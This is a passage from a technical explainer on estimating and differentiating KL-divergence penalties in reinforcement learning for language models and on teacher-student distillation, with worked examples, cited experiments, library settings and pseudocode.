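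Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of Gaussians with standard deviation 1. With means 0.1 apart, the true KL is 0.005 nats. The standard deviation of k1 is 20 times that value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true KL would take about 40,000 samples with k1 and 200 with k3. With means 1 apart, k3's advantage over k1 nearly disappears, as their standard deviations are 1.7 and 2 times the true KL, and k2 is 25% too high on average.

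When the model has almost stopped producing a token that the reference produces often, k3 can be much worse than k1. Take P = (0.7, 0.299, 0.001) from the first section, where C has nearly vanished. The reverse KL is 0.229 nats. For token C, r is 200 and k3 is 194, so C accounts for most of k3's average even though it is drawn only about once in a thousand samples. A batch without C gives about 0.036. The standard deviation of k3 is 6.1, compared with 0.23 for k1.

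Amini and colleagues found this problem when they fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts, and the average KL was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.16 for k1 and 2.54 for k3. The k3 estimates also averaged only 6.28. Amini and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability, but missing a few rare, very large terms would also lower the average. The large terms came from negative reviews, which the original model wrote readily and the fine-tuned one hardly ever wrote. Amini and colleagues compute r over whole responses, so it is a product of many token ratios and can become enormous. Most training code applies k3 to each token and adds the results, which is also unbiased and much less prone to this problem.

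### Why the gradient needs a separate check

Let k be any unbiased estimate of KL(P‖Q). Its average is Σ P(y) k(y), and both factors depend on the parameters θ, so the product rule gives

∇KL(P‖Q) = average of ∇k + average of k · ∇log P(y)

The first term is the path-wise part from the previous section, and the second is the score-function part. Automatic differentiation computes only the path-wise part because it treats the sampled tokens as fixed data, ignoring that a change in θ would have changed which tokens the model drew.

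Developers use the estimate k in one of two places. With *KL in the loss*, they add β·k to the loss and differentiate it, which gives the path-wise term of the gradient. With *KL in the reward*, they treat k as a constant and subtract β·k from the response's reward, which the policy-gradient algorithm multiplies by the score function to give the other term. If k is an unbiased estimate of the divergence, either method gives the correct gradient on average only if the term it omits averages to zero.

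InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, used k1 in the reward, and DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, used k3 in the loss. In the three-token example, the exact gradient of the reverse KL on the logits is (0.176, −0.098, −0.078), and the six combinations average to:

| Estimate | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0.176, −0.098, −0.078) |
| k2 | (0.176, −0.098, −0.078) | (−0.016, 0.000, 0.016) |
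| k3 | (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) | (−0.024, 0.002, 0.022) |

**k1 in the loss** has no restraining effect. Since log Q(y) is a constant, the derivative of k1 is just the score function, which does not depend on the reference. If the model samples A, the gradient on the logits is (0.3, −0.2, −0.1). For B it is (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1), and for C it is (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9). Weighted by their probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, these gradients sum to zero. Each update lowers the probability of the sampled output, and a larger β only increases this noise.

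**k1 in the reward** is correct because the term it omits is the one that averages to zero.

**k2 in the loss** also gives the correct gradient, although k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence itself. The derivative of ½(log r)² is the log-ratio times the score function, which is the expression inside the expectation in the reverse-KL gradient. Differentiating log P(y) times a log-ratio held constant gives the same result.

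With **k3 in the loss**, the average gradient is that of the forward KL instead of the reverse KL. The derivative of k3 is (1 − r) times the score function, ∇log P(y). The score function averages to zero under P, so only the term with r remains. Since P(y) · r = Q(y), the average of that term over P is −Σ Q(y) ∇log P(y), which is the gradient of the forward KL.

This effect comes entirely from the control variate. Tang and Munos point out that if the control variate had a general coefficient λ, the gradient would be λ times the forward-KL gradient. Every choice of λ estimates the same reverse KL, but when the estimate is used as a loss, the penalty ranges from none at λ = 0 to arbitrarily strong as λ grows.

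**Using k3 in the reward** can push the model away from the reference. By the product rule above, the average gradient is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. For token A that is 0.176 − 0.2 = −0.024, so descent raises A's logit even though the model already produces A too often. One step with a learning rate of 1 increases the reverse KL from 0.085 to 0.091 nats. k3 is large when the model gives a token much more or much less probability than the reference does. Token C has the largest penalty, 0.307, because the model produces it too rarely, and the penalty lowers its probability further.

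The error can reinforce itself. As C's probability approaches zero, the reverse-KL gradient on its logit vanishes and the forward-KL gradient approaches −q, so their difference keeps pushing the logit down. The difference does correct the model when it strongly overproduces an output that the reference almost never gives, because the reverse-KL gradient is then larger.

Putting k3 in both positions restores the exact gradient, since (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) plus (−0.024, 0.002, 0.022) is (0.176, −0.098, −0.078).

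### When the choice affects results

Tang and Munos first tested distributions over 100 outputs, so they could compute every gradient exactly. They set the reference's logits at random, added random noise to get the model's logits, and repeated each test 100 times. With more samples, the error of the correct estimates kept falling, while the errors from using k1 and k3 in the loss levelled off. When they trained the model to match the reference using four samples per update, using k1 in the loss made the divergence grow, presumably because its updates are a random walk. Using k3 in the loss reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct estimates did.

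They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The model received a reward for each correct answer and a KL penalty for diverging from its starting point. Putting k1 in the loss was the least efficient method, since the model had to diverge further to reach a given reward. Putting k3 in the loss and using the correct estimate gave similar curves of reward against KL, because the model stayed close to the reference.

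In the distillation runs from the previous section, where the student starts far from its reference, the correct token-level estimate steadily reduced the sequence-level reverse KL, while k3 in the loss made little progress. Part of the reason must be that k3 in the loss optimises a different quantity. Sampling noise probably contributes too, because the weight 1 − r never exceeds 1 for tokens the student overproduces but becomes very large and negative for tokens to which only the teacher gives high probability, and the student rarely samples those.

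Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared four combinations in longer reinforcement learning runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, with five responses per prompt and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

| Combination | Average gradient | Training on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | reverse KL | stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero | unstable at some β for Qwen, and at every β except 0.1 for Llama |
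| k3 in the reward | reverse minus forward KL, plus the effect on later tokens | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | forward KL at each prefix | stable |

Runs with k1 in the loss that remained stable performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as the zero average predicts.

The two stable combinations differed in their final scores. At β = 0.05, Qwen trained with k1 in the reward scored 6.21% higher on two mathematics tests than Qwen trained with k3 in the loss. It scored 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the gain from using k1 in the reward was larger in-domain (15.94%) than outside (3.65%). These are relative gains, so a 6.21% improvement on a score of 50 would be about 3 points.

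Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the unbiased gradient, and a follow-up run on Qwen supports this explanation. Using k1 in both positions, or k3 in both positions, also gives the correct gradient. With β = 0.1 and 150 training steps, both of these choices beat using k3 only in the loss. Using k3 in both positions gave the best scores outside mathematics.

The comparison uses the same β for both combinations, but the same β does not restrain the model equally in each. k1 in the reward penalises each token for the divergence of the whole response, while k3 in the loss penalises each token only for its own divergence, and in the opposite direction of KL. In these experiments a larger β lowered scores throughout, so whichever combination restrained the model less would tend to score better. The models trained with k3 in the loss did end up closer to the reference in forward KL,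 but that is expected from a loss that minimises it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements of divergence and entropy do not explain the gap. Plotting reward against KL over a range of β, as Tang and Munos did, would separate the effect of the gradient's quality from that of the penalty's strength.

### Normalised rewards

k1 in the reward can also fail if the algorithm rescales rewards afterwards. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, report that putting KL in the reward before this step made training collapse for all three models they tried, with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters.

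Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the penalty by a factor that differs from prompt to prompt. When every response in the group is correct, the rewards are identical and only the KL terms distinguish the responses. Normalisation then scales up even tiny differences in KL to the size of a normal reward signal, and β cancels out. Shah and colleagues avoided this because their main experiments used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses and does not divide by the standard deviation.

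The remedy is to normalise the task reward alone and subtract the penalty afterwards. For each token, Yao and colleagues subtract β times the return-to-go of the log-ratios, as in the exact sequence-level gradient. On all six mathematics benchmarks, the 30-billion-parameter model solved more problems within 16 attempts with this method than with k3 in the loss. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, it solved 63.9% with this method and 51.3% with k3 in the loss. Results for the 4-billion-parameter model were mixed, and on AIME 2024 it solved fewer problems with this method (41.1%) than with k3 in the loss (46.5%).

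### Is k3 in the loss a bug?

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang and colleagues, May 2025) also noted that k3 in the loss enforces the forward divergence. Tang and Munos say the two papers interpret this result differently. Zhang and colleagues discuss the loss as one of a range of possible regularisers, whereas Tang and Munos call it a bug.

Forward and reverse KL share a minimum when there is no reward, but with a reward their optima can be far apart. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference gives them equally often, and β is 0.1. Under a reverse-KL penalty, the optimum is proportional to Q(y) exp(reward/β), so the worse answer has a probability of 0.000045. Under a forward-KL penalty, the optimum is βQ(y)/(c − reward), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The worse answer then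 has a probability of 0.048, about a thousand times as much. Tang and Munos confirmed in their 100-output tests that k3 in the loss converges to the forward-KL optimum.

A developer may well prefer the second distribution, because it preserves more of what the reference could do. Using k3 in the loss is reasonable when chosen for that purpose, but it is a bug if the penalty is documented as reverse KL. The logs will then also mislead readers, because the logged value of k3 correctly estimates a reverse KL that the update does not minimise. Even as a forward penalty, k3 weights tokens by the reference at prefixes sampled from the model, so it does not follow the gradient of any sequence-level divergence.

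### Using the whole vocabulary

Prefixes have to be sampled, but a program can compute the token-level KL at each prefix exactly. By the chain rule, adding these exact values along a sampled response gives an unbiased estimate of the sequence-level reverse KL. Amini and colleagues call it a Rao-Blackwellised estimate, after a theorem about replacing a random quantity with its average given partial information. They prove that its variance is never higher than that of k1. The estimate also cannot be negative, because every term is a divergence.

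In the example of two-token responses from the first section, the models disagree about the second token only if the first is C. The sequence-level reverse KL is 0.0936 nats. The Rao-Blackwellised estimate is 0.0851 if the first token is A or B and 0.1702 if it is C. Its standard deviation is 0.026, compared with 0.39 for k1.

The improvement for real text is smaller, because much of the variation comes from which prefixes the model samples. In the film-review test, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, about the same reduction as doubling the number of samples would give. The extra arithmetic takes little compute compared with producing the logits, but the program needs the reference's full distribution at every position instead of one number.

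Computing the token-level KL exactly also gives a better gradient. The exact KL at a prefix sums over the whole vocabulary instead of sampling a token, so differentiating it accounts for every token's probability and gives the correct gradient for that prefix. In the full sequence-level gradient, the terms for later positions only need to be correct on average, so k1, k3 or the exact KL can be used for them. The bias from using k3 in the reward therefore comes entirely from the penalty on the current token.

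Amini and colleagues trained five models with k1 and five with the Rao-Blackwellised gradient. The k1 runs varied widely, while the Rao-Blackwellised runs all reached high reward at moderate KL. They then trained 18 models with each method at different values of β and picked out those that no other model beat on both reward and KL. The Rao-Blackwellised gradient produced 76% of them, and 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. This is good evidence that noise in the KL gradient can affect the outcome, though it comes from only one small model and one easy task.

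When only sampled log-ratios are available, subtracting a baseline from them reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. For a single prefix, Tang and Munos suggest the KL itself as a near-optimal baseline. Subtracting it gives log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − KL(P‖Q), the bracketed term in the exact logit gradient. In practice, the baseline for each response can be the average log-ratio of the other responses to the same prompt. This adds no bias because the average does not depend on the response itself.

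### Stale samples

All these results assume that the responses come from the current model. Many training systems generate a large batch of responses and make several updates with it, or generate responses on one set of machines while another set trains the model. The responses then come from an older version of the model, P_old.

Under stale sampling, using k1 in the loss becomes harmful because the average of ∇log P(y) over P_old is no longer zero. With respect to the logits, this average equals the old probability minus the current one, so descent raises the logit of any token whose probability has risen since sampling and lowers the logit of any token whose probability has fallen. This may be why Shah and colleagues saw worse instability from k1 in the loss once they reused batches.

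When samples come from an older model, P_old, the standard correction is to multiply each sample's estimate k by the importance weight w = P(y)/P_old(y). This gives more weight to responses that the current model produces more often than the old one, so the average of w·k over P_old equals the average of k over P. Amini and colleagues note that automatic differentiation of w·k also gives the complete gradient, w(∇k + k · ∇log P), because the sampling distribution no longer depends on θ. The same weight corrects the gradient when k3 is the loss on fresh samples. In that case w equals 1, but its derivative is the score function, ∇log P, so differentiating w·k adds the missing term, k · ∇log P. The program must therefore differentiate through w and not treat it as a constant.

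The weight for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 500 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 145, so a few responses can dominate the batch. Practitioners usually weight each token by its own ratio instead. According to Shah and colleagues, this gives an unbiased gradient for the token-level KL, but the prefixes still come from the old model. A KL penalty included in the reward gets the same token weights as the rest of the reward. The usual GRPO loss adds its KL term separately, without these weights.

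k2 has a different use with stale data. Tang and Munos cite earlier results that, for samples from another policy, the average squared log-ratio is the only penalty that leaves the optimum of the reverse-KL-regularised objective unchanged. Its gradient is no longer that of the reverse KL, but the model it leads to is the same.

Shah and colleagues tested the four combinations with deliberately stale responses. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, at three levels of delay and with β = 0.005. Training was unstable with no penalty, with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward. k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both stabilised it, even though both have biased gradients in this setting. In a similar run on MATH with Qwen2.5-7B, k1 in the reward again had the better final scores. The penalty seems to help here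 by limiting drift while the data are out of date. In an on-policy test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, however, training without any penalty worked best.

### Library settings

According to Yao and colleagues, many reinforcement learning frameworks favour k3 because it is unbiased and never negative, which are properties of its value. Shah and colleagues list the settings that select k1 in the reward in three common libraries:

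| Library | Settings |
|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left unset |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

verl also has an option that Yao and colleagues call k3+, for use in the loss. It reports the value of k3 but passes back the gradient of k2, so both are correct for the token-level reverse KL on fresh samples. A fourth library, Prime-RL, appeared to have dropped its KL loss term altogether when Shah and colleagues checked. Option names and defaults change between releases, so a developer should test what the installed version computes.

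### A recipe and a unit test

The following pseudocode penalizes the sequence-level reverse KL with k1, for one sampled response:

```
logp   = log P(y_t | prefix t)       # current model, gradient flows
logq   = log Q(y_t | prefix t)       # reference, no gradient
logold = log P_old(y_t | prefix t)   # saved at sampling time, no gradient

k1     = stop_gradient(logp - logq)
cost   = reverse_cumulative_sum(k1)  # this token and all later ones
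weight = advantage - beta * cost     # advantage: reward after normalisation
ratio  = exp(logp - logold)          # equals 1 on fresh samples

loss   = -sum(ratio * weight)        # sum over the tokens of y
```

For logging, the program should compute the KL divergence separately, with the exact sum over the vocabulary or with k3 at each token, because the value of this loss is not an estimate of the divergence.

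A case small enough to enumerate can test the code without any sampling noise. Instead of drawing responses, the test visits each one and weights its gradient by its probability:

```
# advantage = 0, beta = 1, P_old = P
exact = gradient of sum over all y of P(y) * (log P(y) - log Q(y))

estimate = 0
for every possible response y:
    estimate += stop_gradient(P(y)) * gradient of loss(y)

assert estimate is close to exact
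```

One-token responses are enough to find a wrong estimate or a wrong position, but two tokens are necessary to find missing future terms. A suitable case is the two-token example above, with separate logits for the first token and for the second token after each of A, B and C. The gradient on the first token's logits then identifies the implementation:

| Gradient for (A, B, C) | What the code computes |
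|---|---|
| (0.170, −0.100, −0.070) | the exact sequence-level reverse KL |
| (0.176, −0.098, −0.078) | token-level reverse KL, without the later log-ratios |
| (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) | k3 in the loss |
| (−0.030, 0.000, 0.030) | k3 in the reward |
| (0, 0, 0) | k1 in the loss |

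## Distilling a teacher model into a student

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out the modern form of distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They compressed a large model, the teacher, into a small one, the student, by training the student on the teacher's output probabilities, which contain more information than the correct answer alone. For example, a teacher completing "the cat sat on the" might give "mat" 70%, "sofa" 20% and "theorem" almost nothing, from which the student can learn that "sofa" is a reasonable alternative and "theorem" is not.

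To distil a language model, a developer has to choose a teacher, the text on which to compare it with the student, the direction of the KL divergence, and how much of the vocabulary to include at each position.

### Temperature and the factor T²

When a teacher assigns nearly all its probability to one token, the student learns little about the alternatives. For example, if the teacher's probabilities for three tokens are (0.98, 0.019, 0.001), the last two hardly affect the forward KL. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) addressed this by dividing the logits of both models by a temperature T before applying the softmax. At T = 3, the same teacher's probabilities become (0.730, 0.196, 0.074).

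Temperature also shrinks the gradient. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the softened probabilities, the forward-KL gradient on the student's logit i is (pᵢ − qᵢ)/T. The factor 1/T comes from the chain rule. A second factor of 1/T appears because softening brings the two distributions closer together, so the difference pᵢ − qᵢ shrinks as well. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, prove that as T grows, the forward and reverse gradients both approach

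(student's logit i − teacher's logit i) / (V · T²)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and each model's logits are shifted to average zero. Multiplying the loss by T² cancels the shrinkage. For the running example, with P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the forward gradient on A is:

| T | Gradient | Gradient × T² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.215 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 0.203 |

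Multiplying the distillation loss by T², where T is the temperature, matters when the developer adds that loss to another one, such as cross-entropy on correct answers. Without this factor, raising T from 1 to 10 would make the distillation loss's contribution to the gradient about 100 times smaller.

A student that exactly matches the teacher's softened probabilities also matches its original ones, because both require the same differences between logits. Temperature therefore leaves the optimum unchanged, but it affects which errors count most when the student cannot match the teacher exactly.

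### The text on which to compare the models

The simplest source of text is a fixed dataset, such as human-written answers. The teacher processes each answer once without generating anything, and the developer can store the teacher's probabilities for reuse. Text written by the teacher takes more compute because the teacher has to generate it token by token, but the same dataset can be used to train many students. A student can also train on that text with ordinary cross-entropy, without access to the teacher's probabilities. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) call this black-box distillation in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*.

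The student can also generate the training text itself. The teacher then scores all positions of each response in parallel, in a single forward pass. The developer has to query the teacher throughout training, because the student's outputs keep changing and a stored score applies only to the response it was computed for.

These queries address a mismatch between training and use. When a student trains on other people's text, it always predicts the next token from a prefix that someone else wrote. In use, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Suppose the student has a 1% chance at each token of writing something the teacher never would. The chance of writing 500 tokens without such a departure is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and after the first departure the student is in a situation that its training did not cover. The AI company Thinking Machines calls this compounding error in *On-Policy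 Distillation* (October 2025) and considers it most serious for long outputs.

Two methods from 2023, MiniLLM and GKD (Generalized Knowledge Distillation), address this by training on the student's own outputs. MiniLLM starts from the sequence-level reverse KL, an average over those outputs, and keeps the part of the gradient that accounts for each token's effect on later tokens. GKD compares the models token by token and treats the sampled text as fixed data. The developer can mix student outputs with a fixed dataset and choose the divergence independently of that mix.

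Teacher-written text can also cause problems at individual tokens. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) examines positions where the student assigns high probability to one token but the teacher's text contains another that the student gives low probability. In mathematical solutions, many of these conflicts involve spaces, line breaks, digits and formatting symbols, so the student is trained to copy the teacher's notation as well as its reasoning.

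The same paper fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on solutions from different sources and tested it on AIME 2024. Average accuracy was 11.1% after training on the student's own solutions and 8.7% after training on those of an 8-billion-parameter teacher. With the teacher's solutions, the student solved more of the problems at least once in 64 attempts (46.7% against 41.7%), but the test has only 30 problems, so the difference is one or two problems. Training on solutions sampled from a mixture of the two models, which gave the teacher more weight where the student was uncertain, raised the two scores to 11.5% and 50%. It also preserved more of the student's ability to follow instructions than training on the teacher's solutions did.

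### A reward for every token

On the student's own outputs, minimising reverse KL becomes a form of reinforcement learning. Descent flips the sign of the log-ratio in the score-function gradient, so each sampled token gets a weight of

advantage = log Q(yₜ | prefix) − log P(yₜ | prefix)

which is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. In reinforcement learning, an advantage measures how much better an action is than the model's usual behaviour. Here it is positive when the teacher gives the token more probability than the student does. In the running example, the advantages of A, B and C are −0.34, 0.41 and 0.69.

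Ordinary reinforcement learning typically gives one score to a whole response, so training takes many attempts to identify which tokens mattered. The teacher's log-probabilities give a score for each token. Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, which the student treated as pure arithmetic and got wrong. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it was predictable from the text before it.

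The code is almost the same as the recipe in the previous section, but with no task reward, β set to 1, and no sum over later tokens. Thinking Machines tried including later tokens and found no improvement. Since each token's score depends only on the text up to that point, the student can train on unfinished responses, which saves further compute.

The size of the advantage may matter less than its sign. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, replaced the advantage with +1 when the teacher gave the token more probability than the student did and −1 when it gave less. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 65.1% with the signs and 64.1% with the usual advantage. On three coding benchmarks, the averages were 55.2% with the signs and 55.4% with the usual advantage. In another run with the mathematics teacher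 and student, they rewarded only the tokens that the teacher strongly preferred, less than 1.5% of the total, and the student reached 64.5%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that KL may be unnecessary, but the sign rule still reduces a measure of the difference between the two models. Averaged over the next token, its update is a gradient descent step on Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|, which is twice the total variation distance. Like KL, this loss is minimized when P = Q. Several of the teachers in these tests were reinforcement-trained versions of their students or closely related models, so the result may not hold for teachers that differ more from their students.

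### Cost and accuracy

The Qwen3 technical report, from the developers of the Qwen models, made the best-known case for on-policy distillation. It compared two ways of improving an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on teacher outputs. Thinking Machines reproduces the figures, where GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions:

| Training | GPU hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
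|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher outputs only | not reported | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 63.3% |

Distillation produced better scores on both tests with a tenth of the compute.

Thinking Machines then ran a similar experiment, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 solutions from a larger reasoning model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%, using about 1.7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations across both models. If the fine-tuning trend continued, reaching 70% with more teacher-written solutions would take about 2 million of them in total, and 1.5 × 10²¹ operations to train the student. Thinking Machines did not run this larger fine-tuning. On that estimate, distillation takes about a ninth of the compute if the solutions already exist,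 and about a thirtieth if the teacher has to write them. None of these figures includes the compute used to train the teacher.

To compare distillation with reinforcement learning more directly, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's score in fewer than 10 steps. Accounting for shorter responses and smaller batches, Thinking Machines estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute. This saving applies only to copying, since the teacher first had to be trained with reinforcement learning. According to Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, which distillation can then pass on with little compute.

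Distillation can also reuse the same prompt many times. In one run, the student trained on 5,120 responses to a single calculus problem and came close to the teacher's AIME score. Repeated reinforcement learning on one prompt often teaches the model to memorise the final answer. In distillation, the teacher scores every token of each new attempt, so the student can learn more from the same question.

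### Full vocabulary, top K or one token

A response of 1,000 tokens from a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 has 150 million next-token log-probabilities. Patiño, Rasul and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL*, give this as the reason why developers usually keep only the K most likely tokens at each position. Thinking Machines keeps only the token that the student sampled. At two bytes per number, one model's values for one response take up:

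| Comparison | Log-probabilities | Storage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 150 million | 300 MB | memory and data transfer |
| Top 100 tokens | 100,000, plus token numbers | 0.2 MB, plus token numbers | bias from the missing tail |
| Sampled token | 1,000 | 2 KB | sampling noise |

The storage matters most when the teacher is too large to share hardware with the student. Patiño and colleagues ran a 235-billion-parameter teacher on a separate server, and transferring its log-probabilities became a bottleneck. Packing them into binary arrays made each message about five times smaller.

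They also cut the time the student takes to generate 64 responses from 80 seconds to 2 by generating them in one batch instead of one at a time. Their program still processes the responses one at a time, but it doesn't update the weights until it has processed all 64, so the data remains on-policy.

Keeping only the top K tokens changes the loss in a way that depends on how the program treats the remaining tokens. One method rescales both distributions over the shortlist so that each sums to one. The loss then ignores the probability outside the list. Suppose the teacher's probabilities for tokens A, B and C are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the list contains only A and B. A student with probabilities (0.125, 0.075, 0.8) has a loss of zero because its ratio of A to B matches the teacher's, even though it produces C four times as often. The full divergence is 0.83 nats in either direction.

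An alternative is to add up the remaining probability and treat it as one extra token, called a tail bucket. The student then has to match the teacher's total for the tail, but can distribute it among the individual tokens in any way. Merging tokens never increases a KL divergence, so the result is a lower bound on the full value.

Which model selects the list also matters. According to Patiño and colleagues, forward KL uses the teacher's top tokens and reverse KL uses the student's. The student's list can omit a token to which the teacher gives high probability and the student gives very little. Under reverse KL such a token would receive almost no gradient anyway, but under forward KL omitting it removes the gradient that would teach the student to use it.

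Zucchet and Linderman measured how truncation affects the student's entropy in a small simulated model with a vocabulary of 64. When the student selected the list, rescaling left its entropy largely unchanged early in training, while the tail bucket raised it more as K became smaller. When the teacher selected the list, the pattern reversed. Reducing K to save memory may therefore also change how varied the student's outputs are.

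All three comparisons normally require a shared tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. As *WASD* (2026) explains, most distillation losses compare the two models' probabilities at the same vocabulary index. If index 500 means "cat" for the teacher and "ing" for the student, the comparison is meaningless. Different tokenizers may also split a word at different places, so the token positions do not line up. Training on text the teacher has written avoids both problems, because the student can divide it with its own tokenizer.

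Even with a suitable teacher on the same hardware, comparing the student with it takes some extra memory and time. When Wu and colleagues distilled a LLaMA model with 6.7 billion parameters into one with 1.1 billion, peak memory was 35.6 GB and training took 70 minutes. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data used 31.2 GB and took 60 minutes.

### Forward or reverse KL

MiniLLM and several later papers preferred reverse KL because it is mode-seeking. They argue that a small student should reproduce the teacher's main behaviours well and not waste capacity on rare ones. Wu and colleagues object that this argument comes from fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks, and that a softmax is not restricted to that shape. In their simulations, the student converged to the teacher's distribution after about 200 passes with both forward and reverse KL, whatever the distribution's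 shape.

They found a difference only early in training. With forward KL, the student first fitted the tokens that are likely under the teacher, while with reverse KL it first fitted the unlikely ones. Language models rarely train for long enough to erase this difference; MiniLLM, for example, used 10 to 20 passes over its data. The finding about unlikely tokens is compatible with the vanishing gradient of reverse KL, because the student overproduces these tokens, whereas the gradient vanishes for tokens that it hardly ever produces.

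*SelecTKD* (2025) also derives the shared optimum. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) objects that the equivalence holds only if the student has enough capacity and training reaches the exact optimum, conditions that language models rarely meet. The objection is sound, because Wu and colleagues' simulations adjust each probability freely, which a small model with shared parameters cannot do. But it also undermines the simple mode-seeking explanation, because what a limited student learns then depends on its architecture and training time as well as on the loss.

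Wu and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL on two students and three sets of instructions, scoring responses by their word overlap with reference answers. Reverse KL scored higher in five of the six comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.7 points, and forward KL scored higher in the sixth, by 0.8. A weighted combination of the two scored highest in all six. It gave forward KL more weight where the student's largest errors were on tokens to which the teacher assigned high probability.

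Luong and Chen argue that such comparisons put forward KL at a disadvantage by leaving the temperature at 1. They ran similar tests on older models, GPT-2 and OPT, with these average overlap scores:

| Student | Loss | T = 1 | Tuned T |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | forward KL | 19.7 | 25.5 |
| | reverse KL | 23.2 | 23.7 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | forward KL | 25.0 | 29.1 |
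| | reverse KL | 25.2 | 28.6 |

With a tuned temperature, forward KL overtook reverse KL for both students. Luong and Chen attribute this to the softened target, which gives the student more information about the less likely tokens. In reverse KL, the gradient depends on the difference between the two models' original logits, and temperature changes only the gradient's scale and the weight of each token. For OPT, though, temperature helped both losses considerably, and their final scores differed by only 0.5 points. In these experiments, tuning the temperature of forward KL improved the score more than switching to reverse KL did. All training used fixed text, so the results do not show which direction is better for training on the student's own outputs.

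The direction of the divergence has a clearer effect on the variety of the student's outputs. Zucchet and Linderman prove that after training to convergence with forward KL, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus the remaining divergence. At the optimum, multiplying all the logits by a common factor cannot improve the loss, so by the forward gradient formula the average logit is the same under P and Q. The average of −log P is therefore also the same under both. Its average under P is the student's entropy, and its average under Q is the cross-entropy, which equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL. A student that cannot match its teacher is therefore less certain than the teacher on average.

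They also separated the effect of the KL direction from that of the training text by distilling Qwen3 models of three sizes into a student with 0.6 billion parameters. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, on both teacher-written and student-written text. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, but the KL direction had an effect two to three times as large. The reduced variety often associated with on-policy distillation therefore seems to come from the reverse KL usually used with it, although each setting was run only once.

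### Which teacher, and how many

A stronger teacher does not always produce a stronger student. Patiño and colleagues distilled two Qwen3 models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, each into a 4-billion-parameter student. The larger teacher scored almost 10 points higher on AIME 2025, yet the two students finished at about the same level, both far above where they had started. The larger teacher's student also lost about 10% of its score on science questions late in training, while the other student's score stayed fairly stable. Patiño and colleagues suspect that the gap in capacity was too wide. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* proposes that a useful teacher should reason in a way compatible with the student's and have abilities that the student's earlier training did not already provide.

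Developers can also combine several teachers by minimising the student's average divergence from them. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, by Di, Li and colleagues, shows that under forward KL the student converges to the weighted average of the teachers' probabilities. Under reverse KL, it converges to their weighted geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one.

Suppose two teachers with equal weight disagree about the next token, but both consider B a possible second choice:

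| Token | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Forward KL target | Reverse KL target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.4505 | 0.189 |
| B | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.623 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.4505 | 0.189 |

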